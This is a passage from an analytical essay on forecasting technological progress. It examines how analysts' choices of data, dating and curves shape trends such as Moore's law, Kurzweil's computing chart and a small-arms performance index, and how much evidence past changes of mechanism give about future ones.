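Some changes of drift are predictable from the components of a cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, separated the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. In solar power, both parts have become cheaper by about 12 per cent a year. In wind power, turbines have become cheaper by about 4 per cent a year, but the other costs have not fallen at all. A total of this kind has the form

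C(t) = A × e^(−gt) + B.

As the first part of the cost shrinks, the constant B makes up more of the total, so the total falls by a smaller percentage each year even though the trend in each part is unchanged. The forecast is therefore that wind electricity will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar electricity will fall to about $8 in 2050. A drift estimated from the total cost of wind would miss the slowdown. Splitting the cost in this way is a small step towards the causal view because it uses some knowledge of what people pay for when they build a wind farm, but it doesn't require an explanation of why turbines get cheaper.

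Solar power may also help show whether Moore's law or Wright's rule forecasts better. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at the present rate of growth, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Moore's law gives $8 whatever happens to deployment, whereas Wright's rule gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios. They consider the choice between the two unresolved and call for more tests on data not used to fit the model.

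Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research and patents to improve forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested a different set of additions in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors' catalogues to forecast advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components. Adding 20 indicators of the mix of products, the competition between manufacturers and changes in the range on offer did not improve on forecasts based only on the history of the best products. A defender of the causal view could reply that these indicators measure the causes poorly, and M'Hamdi and Jeong point out that the catalogues don't show how many units people bought or what an improvement was worth to them.

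They also found that progress came in jumps. They examined 29 capabilities closely and counted a gain of more than about 26 per cent between successive observations as a substantial advance. Most periods of substantial advance (78 per cent) lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance accounted for 79 per cent of the gain over three years, though this figure is bound to be high because they looked only at three-year periods that began with a large gain.

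If costs behave the same way, five years of data may contain one jump or none, and the estimated drift could be much too high or much too low. Farmer and Lafond checked whether unusually large shocks would better explain their errors and found little evidence that they would. But they studied costs, often averaged over a year and many products, which would smooth out jumps in the best product on sale.

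### An error band as a claim

Holders of the causal view may object that the statisticians have no theory. Farmer and Lafond accept that each technology has its own causes, and they hope that theories will eventually explain why the rates differ so much. In the meantime, a statistician can reply that error bands can be tested without one. If a forecaster gives 95 per cent bands for a hundred unrelated technologies and only 60 of the outcomes fall inside, the bands were too narrow. Farmer and Lafond rejected the model with independent noise because its bands were too narrow in this way. Experts who know a great deal about causes often don't submit to such a test. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

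Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and they projected a fall of about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030. Their model's middle estimate for 2023 is about $0.30 a watt, or roughly $0.33 in 2020 dollars, with a typical error of a factor of two. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 figure at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, well within that range. One success with such a wide range is weak evidence, but the forecast could have failed, and would have if solar prices had followed the same path as the cost of nuclear power.

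The reply is good for the kinds of technology in the sample but less convincing for an unknown successor to the chip. Most of the technologies in these hindcasts kept the same mechanism throughout, so the results are weaker evidence about a technology that works differently. The statistician can widen the band by adding a term such as w²(t − c)², and the wider band would also be testable. Testing it would require hindcasts across many changes of mechanism, with enough data to measure the drift before and after each change.

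## The view that the trend reflects the analyst's choices

To run hindcasts across many changes of mechanism, an analyst must first assemble the record by deciding which machines to include, what each one cost and what year it arrived. Another competent analyst could reasonably decide differently. Critics of composite trends suspect that these choices produce much of the smoothness on the chart. If so, a smooth past gives less reason than it seems to for expecting the next device to fall on the line.

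### Seventy-two charts from one history

An analyst who draws a chart of computing has to choose a measure, such as additions per second per dollar or bits of memory per dollar, and decide which machines to include. Each machine needs a date, which might be the year its maker announced it or the year most customers received theirs. Each also needs a price, and the analyst has to choose a price index to convert 1910 dollars into today's dollars. The analyst also chooses the year the series starts and the curve to draw through it.

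These choices multiply. An analyst who keeps to one list of machines but considers three measures, two price rules, two dating rules, three first years and two curves has

3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72

charts to choose from. A second rule for membership would make it 144. The number alone doesn't discredit a trend, since all 72 charts might look much the same. But they share most of their data, so even if they agreed they would be nothing like 72 independent confirmations.

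A reader can be misled by seeing one chart without knowing about the others. Psychologists and statisticians have studied this problem in experiments. In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called the choices that researchers make while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". If a test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, someone who runs 20 independent versions of it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a reader who sees only that version cannot tell that the others were run.

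The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added that researchers can mislead themselves even when they run only one analysis, if they would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. This could easily happen with a trend. An analyst who finds a relay computer far below the line will naturally look up its price again, and may find a good reason to correct it, but won't recheck a machine that lies on the line. The chart would then look smoother than it should, even if every correction were right.

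Psychology experiments often test whether there is any effect at all. Computers have clearly improved, so the analyst's choices mainly affect estimates of how fast and how steadily they improved, and along which curve.

### Dates, counts and members

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law had become popular partly because people could interpret it flexibly and select the data that supported it. His evidence is useful here because it all concerns integrated circuits, and these choices ought to be easiest within a single technology.

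Tuomi pointed out that it is easy to get a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart if one can move the points sideways, and that most charts of Moore's law do not explain how they date a chip. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but perhaps belong in 1983 if one dates them by the number shipped, which should reflect when they were cheapest to make. The makers of a one-gigabit memory chip demonstrated it in 1997, introduced it in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003.

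The gigabit chip holds 2^16 times as much as the 16-kilobit chip, so sixteen doublings separate them. Dating both chips by when they first became available, 1976 and 1999, gives a doubling time of about 17 months. Using 1983 and 1997 gives ten and a half months, and using 1976 and 2003 gives 20. The last two pairs each mix two dating rules, so using one rule throughout would avoid much of this variation. But readers can check that a chart uses one rule only if the analyst states it.

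Gordon Moore's test of his own prediction depended on what he counted. In 1965, he predicted that by 1975 the chips with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components. In 1975, he reported that the industry had kept up, and his latest example was a memory chip of 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted this chip at about 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000. He also switched, without saying so, from the chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips in existence.

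If the trend starts from the one-transistor chip of 1959, a count of 64,000 in 1975 means doubling every 12 months, and a count of 16,384 means doubling every 14. Intel's 8080 processor, which Tuomi dates to the same year, had only 4,500 transistors, which would mean doubling about every 16 months. Over the next ten years, the fastest of these rates would give nearly six times as much growth as the slowest.

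The choice of which processors to include made an even larger difference. Intel's website listed a processor with 2,250 transistors in 1971 and one with 42 million in 2000, which implies a doubling time of just over two years. Tuomi instead plotted all of Intel's processors up to the Pentium III, including different versions of the same model. He found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Over ten years, these rates would multiply the number of transistors by about 44, 12 and 5.

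The count then rose steeply again because Intel was putting more memory on the same chip as the processor, and memory packs transistors more densely. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with the extra transistors used for memory. An analyst has to decide whether that was a 2.5-fold jump in processor technology or a change in what Intel sold under the same name.

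Some authors quote a rate that doesn't match their own chart. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, noticed that the line in a published chart of Intel processors doubled about every 26 months, while the caption described growth by "a factor of four every three years", which is a doubling every 18 months.

Tuomi concluded that Moore's law had never been valid. That is a fair judgment of the claim that transistor counts doubled regularly every 18 months, which Moore said he had never predicted. It is too harsh if the law is only that counts grew roughly exponentially, because an increase of nearly 19,000-fold in 29 years is hard to explain by selective counting.

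### Tuomi against Kurzweil

In 2003, Tuomi turned to Kurzweil's chart of computing. According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003), the two men were due to debate the law of accelerating returns that year with the biologist Michael Denton at the Accelerating Change conference. They also argued in writing.

Tuomi objected to two of the entries. He disputed Kurzweil's price for the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer, and his placement of Charles Babbage's calculating engine at about 1900. Babbage had designed the machine in the 1830s, and nobody ever built it. Kurzweil replied that two points barely affect the trend, and that the right machine to count at any date is the most cost-effective one.

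The first reply is easy to check. Suppose that 49 machines are spread evenly from 1900 to 2000 and that the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of their performance per dollar. If one machine's value is wrong by δ, the slope changes by

(x − x̄) × δ / S,

where x is the machine's year, x̄ is the average year and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the machines from x̄, which here is about 42,500. A tenfold error makes δ equal to 1. In the year 1900, 50 years from the average, it would change the slope by about 0.0012 a year. Kurzweil's formula implies an average slope of 0.144 a year, so the change is less than 1 per cent. An equally large error in the price of the 7090, which dates from 1959, would have even less effect because the machine is close to the middle of the chart.

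Kurzweil was therefore right about the slope. His claim that the growth rate itself was rising is more sensitive to errors in the data, because it depends heavily on the ends of the record. In the same example, a tenfold error in 1900 changes the estimated bend in the line by about 7 per cent, and a thousandfold error changes it by about 20 per cent. The error in placing Babbage's engine could be more than a thousandfold. If the engine's performance fits Kurzweil's curve in 1900, it would be about 1,700 times what the curve, extended backwards, gives for 1837, when Babbage designed the engine.

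Errors that many machines share are more serious. If the analyst's price index overstated or understated the value for money of every machine before 1950 by a factor of ten, the slope would be wrong by about 10 per cent. Tuomi's two examples don't show that Kurzweil made such a mistake, but they are a reason to check the other entries and to look for errors that are all in the same direction.

### Counting only the best device

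Kurzweil's second reply is a rule for choosing which machines to include, and a sensible one. A customer who wants cheap calculation will look for the best value on sale, so a poor-value machine from the same year is little guide to what the customer could have bought. Someone forecasting what computers will make possible may also care more about the best machine than the average one.

But Kurzweil's own chart doesn't follow the rule. Babbage's engine can't have been the most cost-effective machine of 1900, or of any other year, because nobody could buy one. Kurzweil's 2001 essay described his 49 machines as famous, and a famous machine isn't necessarily good value. To follow the rule, he would have had to remove the engine and any other machine that was worse value than something else on sale at the time.

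The rule also means that chance alone will produce some growth. A line through record-holders, like the ones Nagy and colleagues drew, can never fall, and a line through the best machines currently on sale falls only if the best machine leaves the market or its price rises, which rarely happens.

To see how much, imagine that computing made no progress for a century. Engineers brought out 49 machines whose value for money varied at random, typically by a factor of ten either way. In statistical terms, the logarithms (to base 10) follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first machine would set a record by default, and the number of records expected among all 49 is

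1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/49,

which is about 4.5. The best of the 49 machines would typically be about 170 times better than the average one. An analyst who plotted only the records would therefore draw a rising line through a century in which nothing improved.

That line would rise by a little over two factors of ten, while Kurzweil's formula rises by more than 14. Because records get harder to break, almost 90 per cent of the line's rise would come in the first half of the series, whereas Kurzweil's curve gets steeper.

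The comparison is less reassuring if the number of new machines grows over time. Suppose that machines ten times better than any given standard are ten times rarer than machines that just meet it. The best of n machines then improves in proportion to n, so if the number of designs grows exponentially, the record will improve exponentially even though the average design stays the same. But a thousand times as many designs would improve the record only about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, so counting only the best device can explain why the line never turns down but not how fast computing improved.

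The rule also makes pricing errors matter more. If an analyst enters a price that is ten times too low, the machine will probably set a false record. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, no correctly priced machine will beat that record for more than six years, and the true records of those years will disappear from the chart. Kurzweil's two replies therefore conflict, because two wrong entries hardly matter in a fit through 49 machines but can matter a good deal once the analyst keeps only the record-holders.

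### Eight centuries of small arms

Both sides in the computing dispute agreed on what to measure, but infantry weapons have no accepted measure of performance. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) covers over 120 weapons that a single foot soldier could carry as his main arm, from the longbow to the assault rifle, mostly from Western Europe and the United States. It leaves out pistols, submachine guns and machine guns that need a crew, but keeps every weapon in the data that met its criteria, even those worse than their predecessors.

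The obvious measures gave no regular trend. Muzzle energy, the kinetic energy of the arrow or bullet as it leaves the weapon, rose for centuries and then fell, and neither range nor rate of fire followed a simple curve. The researchers therefore looked for a combination of attributes that would grow regularly. Their composite had the form

F = k × V^a × D^b × M^c × R^d,

where V is muzzle velocity, D effective range, M the mass of the projectile and R the rate of fire. They fitted the exponents together with a curve describing how F grows over time. They called F a "figure of regularity", since regular growth was what they had selected it for.

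They tried five curves. One was an ordinary exponential. In three others the growth rate itself rises, and one of these was Kurzweil's double exponential. The fifth joined two exponentials at 1832, close to the invention of the percussion cap and other improvements to firearms. The researchers chose a curve on which the logarithm of F grows with the square of the time since 1200:

log₁₀ F = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)².

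The accompanying exponents were 2 for velocity, 2.35 for range, 0.61 for mass and 0.39 for rate of fire. The table applies these formulas to seven of the weapons whose attributes Kott and colleagues list.

| Weapon | Year | Muzzle energy (joules) | log₁₀ F | Value on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 110 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne (early hand cannon) | 1350 | 420 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 800 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
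| Wheel lock musket | 1595 | 3,100 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3,400 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,900 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,700 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The curve captures the general rise, but the first guns were a setback on this measure, with the handgonne scoring only about a sixth as much as the longbow. If the researchers had plotted only weapons that outscored all earlier ones, they would have left the first guns off the chart.

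The scores can also depend heavily on a single judgment. The longbow's effective range is listed as 75 metres. An analyst might instead use 150, reasoning that massed archers could shoot at a crowd from much further away than they could hit one man. The longbow's score would then be about five times higher, and higher than that of the harquebus of 1455.

All five curves fitted closely, accounting for 94 to 96 per cent of the variation. Four attributes made of random noise would account for only a few per cent of the variation among 120 weapons, so having a few numbers to adjust doesn't explain the close fit. The attributes of small arms really have changed with time. But if several attributes have changed in a consistent direction, some weighted combination of them will track the date. A good fit then shows that one can roughly tell a weapon's age from its properties, but showing that the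 combination measures something soldiers want requires a further argument.

The choice of curve also changes what the combination measures. With the ordinary exponential, the exponent for rate of fire was 0.02, so doubling the rate of fire adds about 1 per cent to F. With one of the accelerating curves, the exponent was 0.92, so doubling it adds about 89 per cent. The researchers set the ordinary exponential aside partly because designers had worked hard to increase the rate of fire, which made a value near zero implausible. This is a reasonable use of knowledge about weapons, but they applied it after seeing the result.

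Even the speed of growth is partly a convention. The fit determines only the ratios between the exponents, so the researchers could set the exponent for velocity at 2, which lets the formula include kinetic energy. On that scale, F was doubling about every 36 years in 1700 and every 23 years in 2000. If they had set the exponent at 1, all the others would have halved, the fit would have been just as good, and the doubling times would have been twice as long. Comparing doubling times therefore can't show whether small arms have improved faster or slower than some other technology.

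The formula can't be a general law of weapons either. Its curve slopes in the opposite direction before 1200, and it gives a foot soldier of AD 400 the same score as one of AD 2000.

### Later years as a test

Kott and colleagues tested their curves on later weapons. They fitted each curve to data from before 1800 and compared it with the weapons of 1800–1900 and of 1800–2015, then fitted it to data from before 1900 and compared it with those of 1900–2015. The average error for the chosen curve was 11 per cent, the lowest of the five. This seems to be a percentage of the logarithm, since the M27 alone is more than a factor of two below the curve. If so, an 11 per cent error where the logarithm is 6 means that F is off by a factor of between four and five.

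This is much better than relying on fit alone, but it isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers used these errors to help choose the curve and had no unused period left to check it against. The two exponentials joined at 1832 fitted the whole record best, even after a penalty for extra parameters, but did worse on the later years, with an error of 15 per cent. A forecaster in 1800 could not have known about a break in 1832, however, so the comparison was hardly a fair test of that curve.

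The forecast for 2050 puts the logarithm of F at 6.97. The best weapon in the data stood at 6.18, so F would have to grow about sixfold. Kott and colleagues asked whether current research could deliver this. A 10 per cent increase in velocity would add 0.08 to the logarithm, computer-aided aiming that extended the effective range by 70 per cent would add 0.54, and bullets 80 per cent heavier would add 0.16. The total is 0.78, close to the 0.80 they needed. But they had put the possible gain in effective range at 50 to 100 per cent. A gain of 50 per cent would bring the total to about 0.65, and a gain of 100 per cent to about 0.95, so the close match depends partly on the choice of 70 per cent.

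The fitted curve puts the logarithm at about 6.55 in 2019, but by then the best weapon had only reached the curve's level for 1991. To reach 6.97 in 2050, small arms would have to improve nearly twice as fast as the curve rises. The shortfall could be ordinary scatter or the beginning of a slowdown.

The researchers left open whether F measures performance at all, and warned that nobody can design a better weapon just by raising F. They also suggested that analysts study longer periods and a wider range of devices with the same function, to avoid mistaking the peculiarities of one period for the general pattern. This is good advice against choosing too short a record, but each added century brings more weapons whose range and date analysts have to estimate.

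### When the choices do no harm

A defender of composite trends can accept that every chart involves choices. Every measurement of inflation or unemployment does too, and people still learn from those. The choices behind a trend are harmless if the analyst fixed them before seeing the data that test it, or if most reasonable alternatives lead to the same forecast.

Checking whether an analyst fixed the choices beforehand requires a dated statement of the rules, detailed enough for a stranger to apply, and data that came later. This would be fairly simple for small arms. The exponents have been in print since 2019, so anyone can score a new rifle without refitting anything, provided they estimate effective range the same way as before.

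Kurzweil's chart is harder to check like this because his later version changed several choices at once. The earlier chart covered famous machines from the whole century, while the roughly straight line in *The Singularity is Nearer* runs through the best machines since 1939. The growth rate may really have stopped rising, or the line may be straighter because the new chart starts in a different year and selects machines by a different rule. To find out, someone would have to extend the old chart under its original rules and compare the result with the old formula.

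For the second check, an analyst could list every option that a knowledgeable critic would accept, then chart and publish the forecast under each combination. It is best to make this list before seeing the results, because deciding which alternatives are reasonable is itself a choice. Changing one option at a time then shows which choices matter. If the 72 forecasts for 2040 differ mainly because of the choice of curve, there is little point in arguing about the price of the 7090.

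The forecasts need to agree on whatever the user wants to know. All 72 charts might show that computing will be cheaper in 2040 but differ a hundredfold on how much cheaper. Agreement that it will be cheaper might be enough for someone deciding whether to keep investing in software, but not for someone who wants to know when a particular calculation will become affordable.

Comparing charts by different people is a rough version of the same check. Kurzweil's and Moravec's doubling times agree well for the 1950s and less well for the early machines, whose records are presumably poorer. Their agreement would be more impressive if they had used entirely separate sources, but both relied on much the same history of well-known machines.

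Nobody has shown that reasonable choices by the analyst could remove the century's improvement in computing. A wrong price might shift a machine by a factor of ten, and a different date might shift it by a few doublings, but the whole chart rises by more than 14 orders of magnitude. The sceptical view is a much stronger objection to a precise doubling time, or to the claim that growth follows one accelerating curve rather than another. Forecasters need the doubling time and the shape of the curve to predict when anything will happen.

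The analyst still has to choose which device will count as the successor in the next segment. If it is whichever technology turns out to compute most cheaply, the analyst will credit the old trend line with a successor that nobody had named. That is a fair way to define a functional trend, but it makes the prediction that some successor will appear very hard to refute. A forecaster could make that prediction easier to test by writing down now how a candidate has to perform, on which calculations, at what price and by what year.

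## How much evidence the changes of mechanism supply

An analyst could fix every rule in advance, publish all the alternative charts and still have very little evidence about the next change of mechanism. A chart of computing may show hundreds of machines, but they fall into a handful of segments, and only the changes from one segment to the next resemble the change through which the forecaster is projecting the trend. The strength of the argument from survival, and of any hindcast across mechanisms, therefore depends on how many such changes there have been.

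### Machines and segments

Suppose someone has measured the heights of 50 pupils in each of five schools and wants to predict the average height in a sixth. They know the five averages fairly precisely. Measuring 500 pupils in each school would make those averages more precise, but there would still be only five schools from which to judge how much schools differ.

Trends work the same way. Suppose that rates of improvement vary from segment to segment with variance b², and that an analyst has measured the rates of k segments, each with an error variance of e². If the next segment comes from the same population, a forecast that uses the average of the past rates has

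error variance = b² + (b² + e²)/k.

The first b² is included because the next segment may differ from the average, and the remaining terms because k segments give only a rough estimate of that average. Adding more machines reduces only the e² term. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found usable prices and performance figures for 253 devices and sorted them into seven stages, or about 36 devices per stage. Twice as many devices would still have given him seven stages and six transitions.

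### How many transitions there were

Other analysts would count fewer than six transitions. Nordhaus's stages are manual calculation, mechanical machines, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. Kurzweil's list leaves out the first two, which leaves four transitions. Some of the remaining stages also overlap. The relay machines in Nordhaus's data date from 1939 to 1944, but the electromechanical ones continue until 1950 and the tube machines begin in 1942. One could reasonably treat the change from electromechanical machines through relays to tubes as a single transition. Five years is also too short a period to establish how fast relay machines were improving.

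Changes of pace don't line up with changes of mechanism either. Nordhaus found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), estimated that computing had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war (doubling about every 30 years) and by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001 (doubling about every 19 months). This supports the function view fairly well, because computing kept up a rapid average pace after 1940 while its mechanism changed several times. But that average may hide a lot of variation. The 2007 study also measured performance by addition time until about 1944 and by broader tests afterwards, so the measure changed at about the same time as the pace.

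### Gray's three rates

Jim Gray's Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), describes the same history with three growth curves for performance per dollar. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors (1890–1960), every 2.3 years with discrete electronics (1955–1985) and every year from 1985 with very large scale integration, which puts a great many transistors on one chip. These curves are only roughly segments in the sense used here, because the first two overlap by five years, the first covers everything from mechanical calculators to tubes, and the third begins well after the integrated circuit arrived.

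Taken at face value, they give rates of 0.14, 0.43 and 1.0 doublings a year, with a mean of 0.526 and a standard deviation of 0.436. To predict one more draw from a normally distributed population, statisticians use

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the k observed values. For a 95 per cent interval, t would be 1.96 if one knew the true standard deviation. When the only guide to it is three observations, t rises to 4.30. The interval for the next rate is then

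0.526 ± 4.30 × 0.436 × √(4/3),

or about −1.6 to 2.7 doublings a year. At the top of this range, value for money doubles every four and a half months. At the bottom, it halves about every seven months. Nobody expected computers to get worse that quickly, so the three rates have ruled out almost nothing that common sense hadn't. Even the 50 per cent interval runs from doubling every nine years to doubling every 13 months, which covers most of the range between Gray's slowest and fastest curves.

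The calculation assumes that the three rates are independent draws from one normal population and that the next technology will come from the same population. Both assumptions are doubtful. The rates may not be independent, because many of the same companies and buyers were involved in successive periods, and the next technology could be a kind of device unlike any of the three. The interval is still wide if we rule out negative rates, which the normal distribution allows. The same calculation with the logarithms of the rates, which excludes negative values, gives an interval from doubling every 320 years to doubling every week.

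It also treats Gray's rates as exact. Elsewhere in the lecture, he says hardware had been improving by 60 per cent a year since 1985 and software by 40 per cent, which together come to slightly more than a doubling a year. Hardware alone would then have doubled about every 18 months. Using that as the third rate narrows the interval to between −0.9 and 1.75, which is still too wide to be much use.

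More segments would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. Ten segments with the same mean and spread would give an interval of about −0.5 to 1.6. With an unlimited number, it would still be −0.3 to 1.4 because of real variation between technologies.

### Fitting the rise

Gray's rates go up each time, and he remarked that progress seemed to be accelerating. Treating the rates as three draws in no particular order ignores this rise. But three numbers in random order will be in increasing order one time in six, so the rise is weak evidence that rates tend to increase.

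A forecaster who fits the rise anyway has less evidence for estimating the error. A straight line through the three rates predicts about 1.4 doublings a year for the next segment. Fitting it requires estimating two numbers, a starting level and a step, which leaves only one spare observation for judging the likely error. The multiplier t therefore rises from 4.30 to 12.7, and the 95 per cent interval widens to −1.2 to 4.0, even though the points lie close to the line. A model in which each rate is a constant multiple of the one before fits about as well but predicts 2.8 doublings a year, twice as many. A curve with three adjustable numbers would pass exactly through all three points, leaving no way to estimate its error from the data.

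No new mechanism has replaced the integrated circuit since Gray's lecture, and the rate has not kept rising. Coyle and Hampton estimated separate rates for processors before 2005, from 2005 to 2015 and after 2015. They chose 2005 because around then engineers could no longer double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. They chose 2015 partly to make the periods roughly equal. Processors' speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015. So the rate can change while the mechanism stays the same, and the date of the change depends on what one measures. Anyone who counts segments by their rates, as Gray did, would have to decide whether a new one began in 2005, in 2015 or not at all.

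### An illustrative calculation

Three cases may be too few to predict a rate but enough to give some evidence for or against the vaguer forecast that some successor will continue the trend. That forecast only requires classifying each transition as a success or a failure. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that if computing has a common driver, the trend has a 0.9 chance of surviving each change of mechanism, and that without one the chance is 0.5. Suppose also that the transitions are independent once we know whether there is a driver. Four successes out of four are then more likely with a driver than without one by a factor of

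0.9⁴ / 0.5⁴ = 0.656 / 0.0625 ≈ 10.5.

Bayes's theorem tells us to multiply the earlier odds by this factor. Someone who began by giving the driver a 20 per cent chance had odds of 1 to 4. These become about 2.6 to 1, or 72 per cent. The chance that the trend survives the next transition is then

0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79.

The starting point matters less than one might expect. Someone who started at 5 per cent would give the next transition a 64 per cent chance of success, and someone who started at 50 per cent would give it 87 per cent. The table, which uses a starting point of 20 per cent, shows that the number of transitions matters about as much.

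| Transitions counted, all successful | Chance of a common driver | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gray's curves) | 45% | 68% |
| 4 (Kurzweil's technologies) | 72% | 79% |
| 6 (Nordhaus's stages) | 89% | 86% |

A transition is five times as likely to fail without a driver as with one, so if the fifth transition failed, the probability that there is a driver would drop from 72 per cent to 34 per cent.

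The result also depends on what counts as a success. In the example, the trend survives if computing keeps getting cheaper at a broadly similar pace. If success instead required the old doubling time to continue, Gray's record would contain two failures and no successes, and with the same invented probabilities the 20 per cent would fall to 1 per cent. The history that supports expecting some successor to take over therefore counts heavily against expecting the rate to stay the same.

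### If the trend was noticed because it held

So far the calculation assumes that somebody picked computing before knowing how its transitions had gone. Suppose instead that writers on technology looked through many functions for a long, unbroken trend and wrote about the one they found. Without a driver, a function has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four transitions. Among fifty independent functions, there is then a 96 per cent chance that at least one survived. The writers would almost certainly have found a trend to write about whether or not there was a driver, so the four successes add practically nothing. The chance of a driver stays at 20 per cent, and the chance that the next transition succeeds is

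0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

This reasoning applies to a driver that would act in every technology, like the one in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but not if each function either has its own driver or lacks one. If 200 functions out of a thousand had a driver, about 131 of their trends would survive four transitions, along with 50 of the trends in the other 800. A surviving trend would then have a driver with a probability of 131/181, again 72 per cent, however the writer came across it. But the 20 per cent now has to be the true share among all functions, which nobody can work out by looking only at trends that survived.

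### Armstrong's counterfactual test

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to judge such trends without first counting cases. His 2012 post *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* is about models that extend a past pattern without explaining it. The test is to imagine that history had gone differently in some way that fits what we know about how the world works. It casts doubt on the model if such a change would alter the model's inputs, and so its prediction, but not the real outcome, or if it would alter the outcome but not the inputs.

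Armstrong's example is a made-up theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. Suppose huge asteroids had landed in the English Channel after Luther published. The theory would make the same prediction and be wrong. Or suppose Luther had published in 1217 and everyone had ignored him, with the rest of history much as it was. The theory would then predict Western dominance by 1617. Its defender will protest that he obviously meant "unless an asteroid hits", and that the theses needed printing presses and a literate public. Armstrong welcomes this reply because the defender is now stating assumptions and arguing about causes.

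Armstrong applied the test to Hanson's growth modes by imagining different dates and speeds for them. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer. More species suited to domestication could have brought farming sooner, and the ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution. Each change would alter Hanson's forecast without obviously making it easier or harder to build a machine that can do human work. Armstrong also tried the reverse, imagining an easier route to such a machine with the history of farming and industry unchanged. Hanson expected the next mode to come from artificial intelligence or from brain emulations, working copies of human brains on computers. If people had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been much easier to preserve and slice for copying, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s. Armstrong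 concluded that Hanson's model fails.

Armstrong judged that Kurzweil's broadest law also fails. It treats the evolution of life, technology and computing as one accelerating process, so a few extra asteroid impacts would disrupt its timeline. He found Moore's law much harder to disrupt. He imagined that silicon was scarce, that Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered how to print circuits with light, and did not think any of these would clearly have stopped it.

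### The test applied to a composite trend

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, considered a narrower version of Kurzweil's law, limited to computing. They thought it passed their test, since they could find few plausible histories in which technological civilization had lasted through the previous fifty years without exponential progress in computing. They added that Moore's law had continued through changes of technology, "from transistors to GPUs". But GPUs (graphics processors) are integrated circuits made of transistors, and the fifty years go back only to the 1960s, so their verdict covers little more than the present segment of the trend.

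The whole line from 1900 is easier to disturb. When Armstrong altered Hanson's inputs in his post, he suggested that computers could have come earlier if Babbage had completed his machines, or later without Alan Turing and the Second World War. Either change would alter the early part of Kurzweil's chart, and Nordhaus found his one major break at the time of the war. If the transistor had arrived 20 years late, progress could also have nearly stopped for a decade or more once engineers couldn't shrink tubes any further. Computing would probably have recovered in each case. A forecast that some successor will eventually take over therefore passes the test much more easily than a forecast that requires it to arrive on time.

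### Objections to the test

Several readers of the 2012 post thought the test was too subjective. One asked how anybody judges whether a counterfactual is plausible, and said that if the answer is "I said so", the whole argument rests on that assertion. Armstrong replied that a defender of the model can dispute any particular counterfactual, and the two sides are then arguing about something more specific than whether the model seems likely.

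A possible Greek industrial revolution illustrates how such an argument might go. Readers pointed out that early iron was too expensive and too weak to hold steam at useful pressures, and that animals walking in a circle could drive a pump more cheaply until coal mining supplied a fuel that couldn't also serve as animal feed. Another said that people had invented farming separately in at least seven places within a few thousand years, though others doubted that this needed a deep explanation. If these readers are right, the dates of the transitions were harder to shift than Armstrong assumed. One critic added that even a Greek industrial revolution would shorten the gap between farming and industry only from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might move Hanson's forecast by a decade, well within its margin of error.

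Someone else accused Armstrong of testing Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped that too. He answered that he had used the kinds of event that each model was already supposed to cover. Kurzweil's law spans a history that includes many mass extinctions, so it should hold through another. Moore's law spans recessions and political changes. Recessions seem not to have affected it, but communist countries may never have had a Moore's law, so he was willing to limit the law to market economies. This reply is fair, and it makes the test useful even where the verdict is unclear, because it identified a condition that someone extending the trend should check.

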